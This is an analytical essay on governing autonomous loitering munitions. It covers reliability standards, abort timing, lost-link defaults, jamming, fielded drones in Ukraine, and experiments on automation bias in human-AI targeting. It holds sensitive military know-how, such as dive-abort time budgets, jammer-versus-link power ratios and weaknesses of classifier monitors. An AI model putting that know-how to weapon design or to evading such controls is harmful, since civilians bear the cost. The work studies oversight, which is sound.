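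An absolute standard protects civilians from a race to the bottom, but it may be impossible to show that a weapon meets a strict one. MIL-STD-882E generally calls an accident "improbable" if its chance is below one in a million. Showing that wrong attacks are that rare would take about three million trials without a failure. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers, concludes that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in operation, because their parts interact unpredictably and war produces situations that nobody planned for. A state that insisted on near-certainty would have to give up the weapons, which some critics would welcome.

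Wood rejects the absolute standard. He argues that a weapon is reliable only if its users can predict what it will do, and a trained crew can do this better than a novice. Reliability therefore depends on who is using the weapon and for what task. The homing missile, for example, steers for the strongest radio source. If it is fired where civilian transmitters are on the air, it may well hit one, but its users should have expected that, and the fault is theirs. Wood also rejects a direct comparison between machine and soldier. An autonomous weapon needs technicians, armourers and planners, so the fair comparison is between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use ordinary ones. He expects the results to guide where and how armies use a weapon, not to support a verdict on all autonomous weapons.

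The base-rate example supports Wood's main point: the same munition is wrong 1% of the time among tank columns and 91% of the time where there is one target in 1,000 vehicles. But his choice of a missile favors his argument, because its rule fits in one sentence and a crew can learn where not to fire it. A classifier that did well on sandstone and failed in a factory yard can't be summed up that way, so a competent crew may be unable to foresee the kind of error that a competent missile crew would be blamed for. Wood's standard also requires a lot of testing, because if reliability depends on the task, the place and the crew, testers need a new set of trials for each.

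Soldiers also mistake tractors for tanks, especially when they are tired or frightened, but comparing the munition with them is fair only if both see the same pictures for the same time and face the same mixture of vehicles. The number of attacks also matters. If an army made 100 strikes a month with people choosing the targets and 5% were wrong, it would hit five wrong targets. With a cheap munition it might make 1,000 strikes, and an error rate of 2% would mean 20 wrong targets. Crews also tend to check a machine less carefully as it proves reliable, so they may not prevent many of those errors.

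Existing weapons are an even easier standard to meet. A munition that picks out vehicles with 90% accuracy may be an improvement on unobserved artillery fire into a wood where an enemy company is dug in, but it may be much worse than a remotely piloted drone whose operator looks at each target. A programme office that can choose the comparison can probably find one that favours its weapon, so the fairest comparison is with whatever the army would use for the same task without the munition.

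For the example munition, that is probably the remotely piloted version. One group of crews could use each weapon over the same ground, among the same few tanks and many civilian vehicles, while testers counted the wrong attacks and missed targets. This is a better test than any score for the classifier alone, but it also needs many attacks. If one weapon makes wrong attacks 1% of the time and the other 2%, testers would need roughly 2,300 attacks with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

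## Governability: what it takes to stop the weapon

A munition that makes a wrong attack 1% of the time needs something to stop those attacks. For the loitering munition, the American principle of governability consists of four functions: detecting unintended behaviour, limits that the crew sets before launch, an order to break off, and a safe state if the other three fail.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which examines American policy, distinguishes control through a weapon's design from "finger on the button" control, in which a person ends an engagement as a last resort. Unlike control through design, "finger on the button" control requires a working radio link.

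### Noticing that something is wrong

The crew may spot a wrong target on the video if the picture is clear and they are watching. Software on the munition can also check for faults, such as a satellite-navigation position that jumps by a kilometre or a camera that sends only black frames. Checking the classifier's output is much harder because the munition has no correct answer to compare it with.

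Engineers can at least have the software flag pictures unlike those in the training data. Before a network scores a picture, it turns the picture into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features. Engineers record the average features of the training pictures in each class and how widely the features vary around that average. In flight, the software measures how far a new picture's features are from the nearest class average, relative to that variation, and flags the picture if the distance passes a threshold. Another method runs several separately trained networks and flags the pictures on which they disagree.

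If the munition flags a target as unfamiliar while the communications link is working, it can delay its dive until the crew has checked the target. If the link is down, it can abandon the target, but it will then also spare tanks under a new kind of netting. The threshold for raising a flag is a compromise too. If 5% of familiar vehicles trigger a flag, 1,000 of them will produce about 50 false alarms, and crews may start to ignore the flags.

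A more serious weakness is that these methods detect unfamiliar images, while a classifier can also be wrong about images that look familiar. A tractor under a tarpaulin, with a pole sticking out in front, may have features very close to those of the average armoured vehicle, so the classifier scores it 0.91 and no flag appears. Suppose munitions wrongly select ten vehicles, of which four are types absent from the training data and six are ordinary tractors. If the detector flags three of the four and none of the tractors, seven wrong targets produce no warning.

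### Limits set before launch

The 40-minute limit is the easiest to enforce because it needs only a clock and a few lines of code, and it works even if the classifier and the radio have both failed. Fuel or battery life also limits how long the weapon can fly. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts these weapons with mines, which can stay in place for long periods.

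The munition enforces the limit on area by comparing its position with the edges of the square, so it needs an accurate position. An enemy who jams the radio link may well jam satellite navigation too. If the munition then relied on its airspeed and compass, an unmeasured wind of 5 m/s would push it 300 m off course every minute, or 3 km in ten minutes. Matching the ground below to stored pictures would correct the error. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian attack drones that navigate this way when Ukraine jams satellite signals. The same technique could keep a munition inside its square, although it would work less well over snow or featureless fields.

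A careful designer would also leave a margin for error and have the mission end if the likely error exceeded it. A margin of 500 m inside each edge would shrink the search area by over a third, from 25 to 16 square kilometres.

The limit on target type is the weakest because the classifier enforces it. If the classifier mistakes an ambulance for an armoured carrier, setting the target class to "armoured vehicles" won't protect the ambulance. The limits on time and area don't depend on the classifier, but they only restrict when and where it can make that error.

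These limits give more protection the more tightly the crew sets them. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) found that the anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions they surveyed could fly for 15 minutes to 6 hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 km. A circle with a 50 km radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres, more than 300 times the area of the example square. Bode and Watts want states to limit both area and duration, and to keep loitering munitions that act as autonomous weapons out of populated areas.

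*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes making instructions set before deployment the main form of control, with "advance control directives" that tie the weapon's actions to a responsible commander. This suits a weapon that may lose its link, but the instructions reflect only what the commander knew at launch, and a medical unit could have moved into the square by minute 40.

### Twelve seconds to break off

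Suppose the munition selects a tractor and dives on it from 600 m at 50 m/s, so the dive lasts 12 seconds. The other times below are illustrative, and a programme office would have to measure them with its own crews and radios.

| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The dive begins | – | 12 s |
| The picture reaches the crew | 0.5 s | 11.5 s |
| The crew notices that the target looks wrong | 3 s | 8.5 s |
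| The crew decides to break off | 4 s | 4.5 s |
| The crew gives the order | 1 s | 3.5 s |
| The order reaches the munition | 0.5 s | 3 s |
| The munition pulls out of the dive | 2 s | 1 s |

The last step depends on how tightly the munition can turn. At 50 m/s, a turn at three times the acceleration of gravity has a radius of about 85 m. From a vertical dive, the munition must therefore start to pull out at least 1.7 seconds before impact.

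The crew has one second to spare. They would lose it if the delay in each direction rose to one second, or if they were looking at a map when the dive began. From 500 m, the dive would last only ten seconds, and the order would come too late.

Designers can give the crew more time to stop an attack by making the munition circle for ten seconds after it selects a target, or by starting its dive from higher up. Circling also gives the target time to hide and the enemy time to shoot at the munition. From higher up, the target vehicle appears smaller in the image, so the classifier and the crew are both more likely to misjudge it. The easiest fix on paper is to assume that crews decide in two seconds instead of four, so testers should time crews on unclear targets and count how often they are right.

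#### One operator, several munitions

In this example, each dive takes eight seconds of an operator's attention: three to notice it, four to decide and one to give the order. That leaves only one second to spare, so an operator who deals with one dive will be too late to stop any other that starts less than seven seconds after it.

If ten munitions dive at random moments over 40 minutes, there is a 23% chance that at least two start within seven seconds of each other, too close for the operator to check both. Dives in real attacks will be more bunched than this, since several munitions may find the same column. If all ten dive within one minute, at least one such overlap is certain, because nine gaps of seven seconds add up to 63 seconds, and if all ten dive at once, the operator can check only one of them.

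WB Group, which makes the Polish Warmate munition, claims that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of them in coordinated attacks, according to Bode and Watts. The operator may well be able to steer ten munitions, but the time budget suggests that they could not judge ten targets. One order could stop all ten dives, but if only one target were doubtful, it would also cancel nine attacks that might be sound, so the operator might hesitate to give it.

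Armies still have good reasons to give each operator more weapons. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says this is one purpose of autonomy, since Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Experts told Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, and drone swarms make that even more likely.

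### When the order cannot arrive

The time budget depends on a working link, but armies often want autonomy because they expect to lose the link. The Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied. In those conditions, the crew can't order the weapon to break off, and only the limits set before launch still constrain it.

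A jammer near the munition has an advantage over a distant crew, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the crew is 20 km from the munition and a jammer of equal power is 1 km away, the jammer's signal reaches the munition 400 times as strong as the crew's. Its advantage grows as the munition dives towards whatever the jammer is protecting. The same jammer has more difficulty blocking the pictures the munition sends back, because the jammer and the munition are about equally far from the crew. A crew might therefore watch the munition dive on an ambulance and be unable to stop it.

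A link can also fail without enemy interference. The Hornet munitions that Ukraine uses communicate through Starlink satellites, and a former drone operator quoted by 24 Канал said the signal can drop out during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive. The crew would then lose contact just when they needed to call off the attack.

Designers have to decide in advance what the munition does when contact is lost:

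| Default | Cost in effectiveness | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to search and attack | None from the loss of contact itself | Nobody can stop a wrong attack before the time limit |
| Finish only an attack the crew has approved | Loses every target found after contact ends | A person has seen the target, but can't react if a civilian car pulls up beside it |
| Return | A jammer is enough to protect the target, and the munition may lead the enemy to the crew | Low in the square, but an armed aircraft flies home over other places |
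| Self-destruct | Loses both the attack and the munition | Debris, or an unexploded warhead if the mechanism fails |

If an enemy jams the link on 60% of missions, a munition that always returns or destroys itself when the link is lost can attack on only 40%. An army would then need two and a half times as many munitions to make the same number of attacks, and the enemy would have a strong incentive to buy more jammers. The army is therefore likely to choose "continue", which Directive 3000.09 does not clearly forbid.

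The best default depends on the place. "Continue" may be defensible over a front line that civilians left long ago, but it is reckless over a town. The crew could set the default before each launch, along with the square and the target class, and the designers could make "return" the setting unless someone changes it.

On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered Russian drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47, according to the mayor. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports how Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, explained the drones' ability to keep attacking despite jamming. Kyiv jams both satellite navigation and radio control. Shahed drones that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, but Beskrestnov said that Russia used a different algorithm that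 day. The drones picked targets with their on-board systems and attacked more or less at random. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him to the same effect.

This is one Ukrainian official's account, given the same day. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone debris sets cars ablaze near Kyiv opera house* (2026) attributes the car fires near the opera house to falling debris, so those fires are not evidence of what the drones selected. But if Beskrestnov is right, jamming changed where the drones struck without stopping the attacks. Jamming such a weapon may therefore protect its intended target but endanger people nearby.

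One way to keep control of a drone is to use a link that nobody can jam, such as a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that drones trailing such a cable now make up 70% of those the Guard uses, up from about 20%. A person can steer such a drone all the way to the target, so it needs less autonomy. A cable would not suit a munition that circles for 40 minutes, because the cable would soon snag or tangle.

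### A safe state for something that flies

A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but a munition that switches off in the air falls. The closest it can get to a safe state is to disarm its warhead and then land or crash somewhere empty. Brookings notes that some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again after refuelling.

The mechanism that stops the weapon should not depend on the computer that may have failed. Engineers can fit a small separate circuit, called a watchdog, that receives a signal from the main computer every fraction of a second and disarms the warhead if the signal stops. A watchdog detects a frozen computer, but not a classifier that is running normally and has classified an ambulance as a target.

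Disarming a munition can leave an unexploded warhead where people may find it. Bode and Watts describe photographs from March 2022 of unexploded Russian KUB munitions in Kyiv, armed with fragmentation warheads, that had either malfunctioned or come down under Ukrainian jamming. A good design would therefore make the warhead permanently inert or destroy it over empty ground, though destroying it there again requires the munition to determine its position.

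### What fielded weapons can do

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions using public sources, and added case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Makers or analysts described most of the 24 as having an "abort/wave-off" function, which lets an operator cancel a strike if, for example, a civilian walks into view. At least eight also seemed to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded that many had a "latent" ability to attack without further human action, even though their makers presented them as needing a person to approve each strike.

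Two Israeli munitions, the Harpy and the later Harop, give their operators very different degrees of control over an attack. The operator of a Harpy sends it to an area, where it searches for a set type of radar signal and homes in on one without direct supervision. If the enemy switches the radar off, the Harpy abandons its dive and goes back to circling without any action by the operator. The Harop carries a camera, and its operator picks the target on video, can abort the dive, and can then attack again with the same munition.

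The catalogue relies heavily on advertising, and an advertised abort function may not work under jamming. Outsiders also cannot tell which mode a crew used. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection, but the head of the manufacturer replied that its autonomous technology was mostly for navigation. Bode and Watts could not determine which account was correct. They recommend a binding treaty and real-time human assessment of each target, which in practice would rule out attacks once the data link is lost.

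Since that study came out in May 2023, designers have used more of this latent ability. Ukrainian drones commonly have a target lock: the operator marks an object, and the software follows it and completes the attack even if the link drops. 24 Канал describes the TFL-1, a module that adds target lock to various drones. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew drones in Ukraine to the target by hand and left only the last stretch to neural networks. These drones follow the second default in the table above. A person chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack after the link fails.

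In July, investigators found a Russian Molniya drone that carried a camera and a computer but lacked the usual control antenna, according to Litnarovych's *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (2026). Unless it had some other receiver, nobody could have called it off after launch. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that another Molniya killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target.

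Defences for ships and bases are older and faster, yet easier to govern. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) gives three reasons: the users know roughly where the weapon will fire, they are on the spot and can switch it off, and its targets are simple ones, such as missiles in the sky. They can also send the order to stop by wire. But a missile at 300 m/s covers the last 2 km in under seven seconds, so the crew's control lies mostly in choosing when to turn on the automatic mode. This is not foolproof, as the Patriot system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 showed. Switching the weapon off isn't safe here either, because it leaves the ship undefended.

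The table below adds the CBU-105, an American bomb that scatters 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, as described in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

| Weapon | What picks the individual target | What can stop an attack | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Software, from radar signals | The radar going silent | Bode and Watts |
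| Harop | Operator, on video | An order from the operator | Bode and Watts |
| Aegis and Patriot, automatic mode | Software | Operators returning the system to human control | CNAS |
| CBU-105 | Each submunition, within a group that a person chose | In practice nothing after release | CNAS |
| Drones with a TFL-1 module | Operator, before the lock | Presumably the operator, until the link drops | 24 Канал |
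| Molniya without a control antenna | Apparently software | Apparently nothing after launch | Litnarovych |

### The case against a compulsory abort

In the CNAS text, Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues that a blanket duty to supervise weapons in real time and be able to deactivate them is "neither realistic nor desirable". The CBU-105's submunitions attack within seconds of release, so supervising them would take 40 operators. Such a rule might lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which could cause more collateral damage.

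The data link can also be a liability. A munition that transmits pictures gives away its position, and an enemy who learned to forge the order to call off an attack could protect every target. Work recounts that the United States developed the LOCAAS, a munition meant to search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because Pentagon leaders feared unintended attacks. A data link could have addressed that concern, but it would have added cost and vulnerabilities.

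The CBU-105 example is convincing for that weapon, because a person picks the group of vehicles and the submunitions optimally cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. The example square is more than 350 times as large, and the munition may search it for 40 minutes, so far more can change between the human decision and the impact. The LOCAAS example supports the opposing argument at least as well, since the Pentagon preferred no weapon to one that nobody could call back.

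Engineers have partial answers to attacks on the link. The munition can reject any order without a valid cryptographic code, and a receiver that never transmits does not reveal the munition's position. An order to break off is also far easier to get through than video, because it might need only 100 bits, while video needs perhaps a million bits a second. If the crew's transmitter spent a full second on the order, each bit would carry 10,000 times the energy of a bit of video sent at the same power, which would more than offset the jammer's 400-fold advantage in the earlier example. A stronger or closer jammer could still win, and the extra second would use up all the time the crew had to spare.

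An abort function does not have to slow the weapon down. Waiting for approval delays every attack, whereas an attack that a crew can interrupt goes ahead unless they object. Any delay it does add comes from longer dives or extra circling, and a programme office can weigh that delay against the wrong attacks that crews stop in trials.

Policies differ on whether people must be able to stop a weapon after launch. Work notes that Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to be able to intervene throughout an attack, although US senators have proposed making a termination function compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, but it exempts military ones. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control in which the ability to override counts for 30%. A weapon gets 0 on that item if it has no way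 to abort, 0.5 if the abort channel may be unavailable, and 1 if it always works. The example munition would get 0.5. But a weapon that nobody could stop could still score 0.7 overall, so a weighted average is a poor way to judge a function that people need when the others have failed.

Even without a link, an army can stop the munitions it has not yet launched. If it plans to launch 100 in ten waves of ten and learns after the second wave that they are hitting ambulances, it can hold back the other 80. To learn this in time, it needs pictures sent by the first munitions before impact, or a reconnaissance drone that stays to film what they hit.

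## How operators decide when a machine advises or acts

The time budget for a dive allowed the crew four seconds to decide, on the assumption that they would decide well. Whether they do depends partly on how months of working with the munition have affected their attention, trust and skill.

### What supervision does to people

Someone who picks out targets on video has to keep watching it, but someone who supervises a munition that picks its own targets can look away for most of the 40 minutes, and usually nothing bad happens. As the supervisor's attention drifts to the map or the radio, she loses track of where the munition is and what lies around it, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. When the munition begins a dive, she has to work out both again before she can judge the target. Kong and colleagues list this loss among the likely effects of working with automation,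 along with "automation surprises", in which a machine does something its user did not expect.

An operator is complacent if she checks the machine less than its record and the stakes justify. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an officer at headquarters orders artillery fire on a tractor because the software listed it as a tank. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a crew lets a dive continue because no "unfamiliar target" flag appeared.

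Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often the machine is right in the situation at hand. If the machine gave a confidence score of 0.91 for an armoured vehicle, a crew with calibrated trust would rely on it much less over a square where such vehicles are rare than on the test range. But crews often don't learn what their munitions hit, so their trust may simply grow with the number of uneventful flights.

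Skills also fade without practice. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, an editorial, lists skill decay as one drawback of autonomous systems. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related concern, moral deskilling, in which soldiers who leave hard choices to software may lose the ability to make them. An hour-long experiment can't measure either effect. But a crew that rarely identifies vehicles itself will probably be out of practice when it encounters snow or a new kind of netting, which is when the classifier most needs checking.

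A more reliable machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator has good reason to keep checking when half the nominations are wrong. But if one in 100 is wrong and she supervises one dive a day, an error comes up about once every three months. By then she may have stopped checking, and she has had little chance to learn what an error looks like.

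Operators' decisions also depend on whether the machine advises or acts. The officer at headquarters has to order an attack for it to happen, whereas the munition's crew has to intervene to stop one. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An unsure operator may therefore find it easier to let a dive continue than to order an attack. Most of the experiments below tested advice, so they may understate how often a crew would let a wrong attack go ahead.

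A system that acts without waiting for a person can also be the safer design. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, describe a system on F-16 fighters that, when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, takes the controls, levels the wings and pulls up. It had saved 13 pilots by the time they wrote. But its task is far easier than the munition's, because it only has to compare the aircraft's position, attitude and speed with the terrain.

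### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were directing an armed drone and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

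When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 students) and 67.3% in the second (423 Americans recruited online). The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Over all 12 trials, the drop would be about half as large, because people almost never changed an answer that the robot had endorsed.

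The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 67.9% of the answers disputed by a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and 65.1% of those disputed by a plain device that gave its verdict in a text box. A plain military display would therefore do little to keep operators from deferring to the machine. Participants changed their answers somewhat less often when they had first identified the people below as allies.

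Most participants behaved sensibly given what they believed. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and people should often change their minds when a better-qualified adviser disagrees with them. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without evidence, since nobody told them during the task who had been right. Uncertainty also played a part, as students who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not.

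The main weakness is that participants could check their answers only against memory, because the photograph that reappeared held no clue to its missing symbol. The munition's crew, by contrast, can look for a gun barrel. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not especially stressful and does not resemble real military procedures, and they want trials with military personnel. Their percentages are good evidence that people defer when they are unsure and can't check, but not good evidence of how often a crew would defer.

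### Nine countries, and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

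Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That includes rounds in which the advice matched their own answer, so the rate after a disagreement was probably much higher. When the advice came from AI, the rate also depended on how much people knew about AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, it is 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, peaks at 25%, and falls to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The estimate for those with the most knowledge is less certain, because only 25 of 9,016 people fully answered both knowledge questions.

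Some of the advice was right, so how often people switched matters less than whether switching corrected a mistake or created one. Among those who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The task was also very hard for most people. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and so had little reason to defend a first answer.

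In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were less prone to bias and their trust was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but other explanations are possible. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test before July 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

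### When people can see for themselves

Dobos and colleagues found no sign of overtrust. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and asked them to play a gunner protecting a patrol. A stranger appeared carrying a rifle or a camera in one setting, and a gun or a phone in the other. In some clips, labels like those of target-recognition software named the objects on the screen, sometimes wrongly. The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets correctly chose to shoot or hold fire.

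With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a label that names an object is a weaker prompt than a robot that argues. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident in what they saw. That fits Holbrook's results well, because people deferred to the machine when they had only a fading memory to go on and ignored it when they could see the rifle. The Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were also more reluctant than credulous.

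This pattern is only partly reassuring for the munition. A crew with a sharp picture will probably trust what it sees, while a crew with a grainy one will be unsure and inclined to defer to the classifier. But grainy pictures are also harder for the classifier, as the tests on footage from Ukraine suggested, so the crew may defer to it most when it is least reliable.

#### Moral judgement and responsibility

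Cadets seem open to influence from AI when a military choice has no visible right answer. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test how autonomous systems affect such choices. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

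The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Yet in the difficult cases, they scored higher on an implicit measure of agency, the feeling of having caused something. Psychologists often measure this by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter to people who feel they caused it. People can therefore feel in control without feeling responsible, so an army can't assume that a crew at the controls will feel responsible for the strike.

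*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 US cadets who worked on command exercises with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a person changed their answer, so the robot was about as persuasive as the person. When the assistant then recommended sparing civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Every cadet received advice, however, so some may have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice.

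### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. The second result runs against the assumption, common in armies, that a person and a machine together will beat either alone. Both figures are Hedges' g, which puts scores from different tasks on one scale.

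The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They suggest that people know when to overrule the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

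Newer evidence suggests that the overall loss has persisted, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract the data, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The software may have misread some papers, and the human checks were small, but the two analyses agree closely despite sharing almost no studies.

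If a munition's classifier is better than its crew at telling tanks from tractors, giving the crew a veto may lower the share of vehicles the team identifies correctly. That alone is not a reason to remove the crew, because an accuracy score leaves out the people near a target and may count a missed tank and a struck ambulance as equal mistakes. But it does weaken the common assumption that a person will correct the machine's mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. *Confirmation bias* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

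### What the crew adds to the error

In the earlier example with 10 lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles, the classifier made 9.5 correct nominations and 9.9 wrong ones. Suppose the crew sees every nomination in time to stop the attack. With the same classifier and test scores, a crew that rejects 90% of the wrong nominations lets through about 1 (9.9 × 0.1), and a crew that rejects 30% lets through about 7 (9.9 × 0.7).

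This sum leaves out the correct nominations that a crew refuses. The table adds them, with invented rejection rates:

| Crew | Wrong nominations rejected | Correct nominations rejected | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 51% |
| Deferential | 30% | 5% | 6.9 | 9.0 | 43% |
| Attentive | 90% | 20% | 1.0 | 7.6 | 12% |
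| Distrustful | 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 51% |

The distrustful crew stops as many wrong attacks as the attentive one, but only because it rejects nine in ten nominations regardless of what they show. Half of its few attacks are still wrong. A programme office that measured only how many wrong nominations each crew rejects would rate the two equally.

A better classifier doesn't always make the team safer for civilians. Suppose engineers cut false alarms tenfold, so that only 0.99 nominations are wrong on average, and the crew stops checking because it now rarely finds an error. The munitions then make 0.99 wrong attacks, the same number as with the old classifier and an attentive crew, and about two more correct ones.

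If an enemy jams the link on 60% of missions and the munitions attack anyway, the attentive crew can check only the other 40%. About 6.3 wrong attacks then get through on average (0.6 × 9.9 + 0.4 × 0.99), nearly as many as with a deferential crew and a perfect link.

The table also treats all wrong nominations as equally easy to spot. The tractor that fools the classifier, with a pole sticking out from under its tarpaulin, is likely to fool the crew too. If testers measured the 90% on delivery vans, the rate for such tractors could be much lower. The classifier also fails to nominate half a target on average, and the crew cannot recover what it misses.

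### From volunteers to trained crews

None of these experiments tested a working crew with a real weapon, and there are reasons to expect a crew to do better than students and online volunteers. A trained crew should be good at its task, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right followed the AI less often (18% of the time) than those who got none right (more than 25%). In the AutoAnalysis data, people hired through online crowdwork platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how well teams perform.

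Other differences point the other way. Volunteers use an unfamiliar aid for a few minutes, while a crew might see the munition choose targets correctly for months, which is how complacency develops. Real crews are also tired, frightened and short of time. Military life may also change how people experience their choices. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* reports that junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians. Cadets resemble crews more than volunteers do, but most have never had to live with the result of a strike.

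The laboratory percentages therefore shouldn't go into the munition's safety case. The conditions that raise or lower deference are more likely to carry over: how good people are at the task, how sure they are and whether they can check the machine's output. A programme office would have to measure its own crews' rejection rates with the real display and time limit.

### What helps

Lyell and Coiera's finding about accurate aids suggests training crews on failures. Instructors could plant ambulances and tractors among the nominations in a simulator, far more often than they would occur on operations, and then tell crews which ones they missed. The exercise would also produce the rejection rates for the table. By the formula used earlier for the munition, a crew must catch 29 errors in a row to show that it catches at least 90% of them. If only one nomination in 100 were wrong, testers who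 waited for natural errors would need about 2,900 nominations. The training would need repeating, since months of uneventful flights could undo it. Lyons and colleagues go further and propose training people together with the AI they will use, so that each adapts to the other, but they did not test this.

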